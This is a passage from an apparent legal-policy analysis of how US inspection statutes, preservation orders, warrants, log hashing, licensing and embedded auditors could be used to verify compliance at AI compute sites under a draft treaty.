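The two statutes penalize recordkeeping violations, and federal law also allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. These penalties deter some people from destroying records, but they do not restore files that have already been deleted.

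Congress could make the inspection notice a preservation order as well. Once it arrived, the company would have to keep its logs, network records and saved copies of models, whether or not it consented to the inspection. The company would still have the full right to refuse, since nobody from the government would see the files without consent or a warrant.

The Stored Communications Act already works in a similar way. Officials can require an online service to preserve a customer's records for 90 days without going to a judge, and they can renew the request once. The law covers companies that provide communication or computing services to others, so it might not reach a developer that uses only its own chips. A defendant may argue that forced preservation is itself a seizure. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), but the Supreme Court has not decided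 the question.

An order to preserve evidence also depends on the company obeying it. To help detect violations, Congress could require each registered site to send BIS a daily hash of its logs, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about their contents. If anyone later changed a log, it would no longer match its fingerprint. Hashing would cost companies little, though storing every saved copy of a large model could be expensive. Hashes also cannot show that a log was false when the company created it.

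At an undeclared site, serving a preservation order would warn the owner. The government has a better option if it already has probable cause. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court approved of police keeping a man from entering his home alone for about two hours while they got a warrant, because they reasonably feared he would destroy his marijuana. Agents could secure the Nebraska warehouse the same way, but an employee elsewhere could still erase the machines over the internet. Cutting the connection would prevent that, but it would also interrupt service to any lawful customers. Congress could let a judge approve the disconnection and the search together, and waive the request for consent when there was good reason to expect deletion. An innocent owner would then lose the chance to explain before agents came in.

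### From visits to permanent monitoring

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in 2026 that physical inspection cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty's methods for permanent verification include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the company described it correctly. Chips that could securely report their own use might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that good versions were two to five years away. If the treaty body could not verify how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

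The chemical statute does not allow continuous monitoring. Each warrant must state when the inspection will end, and the Act requires inspections to finish "with reasonable promptness". One notice can cover several entries during an inspection, but BIS could not use that to justify a permanent presence. The nuclear statute is only slightly looser, since its warrants state how long the visit is expected to last but not the latest it can end.

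Part 716 of the chemical rules subjects Schedule 1 facilities to monitoring with permanent on-site instruments, although BIS does not anticipate any at the private plants it covers. The U.S. Code also lets a facility agreement replace the Act's usual inspection procedures. An AI statute could use such agreements to specify where cameras go and who may view the footage. But the owner is not a party to a facility agreement, so the government would still need the owner's consent or some other legal basis for installing the cameras.

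One possible basis is a standing warrant, which would authorize monitoring for a fixed period. Judges already issue wiretap orders for up to 30 days at a time. The limits on these orders partly reflect *Berger v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that allowed two months of eavesdropping on a single showing of cause. The Court compared the two months of eavesdropping to a series of separate searches. A warrant for AI monitoring could list each sensor and last 90 days, to match the updates to the chip register. BIS would have to make its showings again for each renewal.

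It is uncertain whether courts would accept this for a company that nobody suspects, because *Camara* and *Barlow's* concerned visits rather than continuous monitoring, and wiretap orders require probable cause of a crime. A judge who renewed the same warrant every 90 days for years might also come close to the rubber-stamping that Justice Clark feared.

Permanent monitoring could also require compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property, and so had to pay them, when it let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. An owner with foreign inspectors in the building all year would have a stronger claim, unless an exception applied. The Court recognized one for access that the government requires in return for a permit or license, such as health and safety inspections.

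That exception is a good reason to consider making monitoring a license condition. Scher and colleagues point to two industries that already accept something similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. But these inspectors are American officials enforcing safety rules, not representatives of a foreign rival. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors had a permanent post at the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where they checked vehicles coming out but did not work inside.

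Congress could require a license for any site with more than 10,000 H100 chips and make the license conditional on sensors, daily hashes and preserved logs. Inspectors would still need consent or a warrant to search offices or read code. Hospitals and universities with a few servers would not need a license.

This would preserve much, but not all, of the 1998 design. A company that must accept sensors to stay in business has no real choice, and the chemical statute bans forced waivers to prevent that kind of pressure. Congress would have to write an explicit exception rather than leave the conflict unresolved, as it did for nuclear licensees. It should also guarantee a prompt hearing before officials order an owner to switch off its chips, since a mistaken order could cost a large data center millions of dollars a day. Smaller sites would not be permanently monitored, even though some could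 complete a banned run within days.

Embedded auditors are the hardest to fit into any of these procedures. The draft treaty would place auditors from the United States and China in selected high-risk organizations, while *Research Restriction Verification*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would draw them from an international agency. American companies would presumably find the agency's staff easier to accept. But a research group with few chips would need no license, and warrants are poorly suited to the open-ended access auditors would need. Congress could reserve compulsory auditors for organizations that had already broken the rules, much as prosecutors now require some companies to accept an outside monitor as part of settling a criminal case. The auditors would then arrive only after a first violation, which may be too late if it produced a dangerous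 model.
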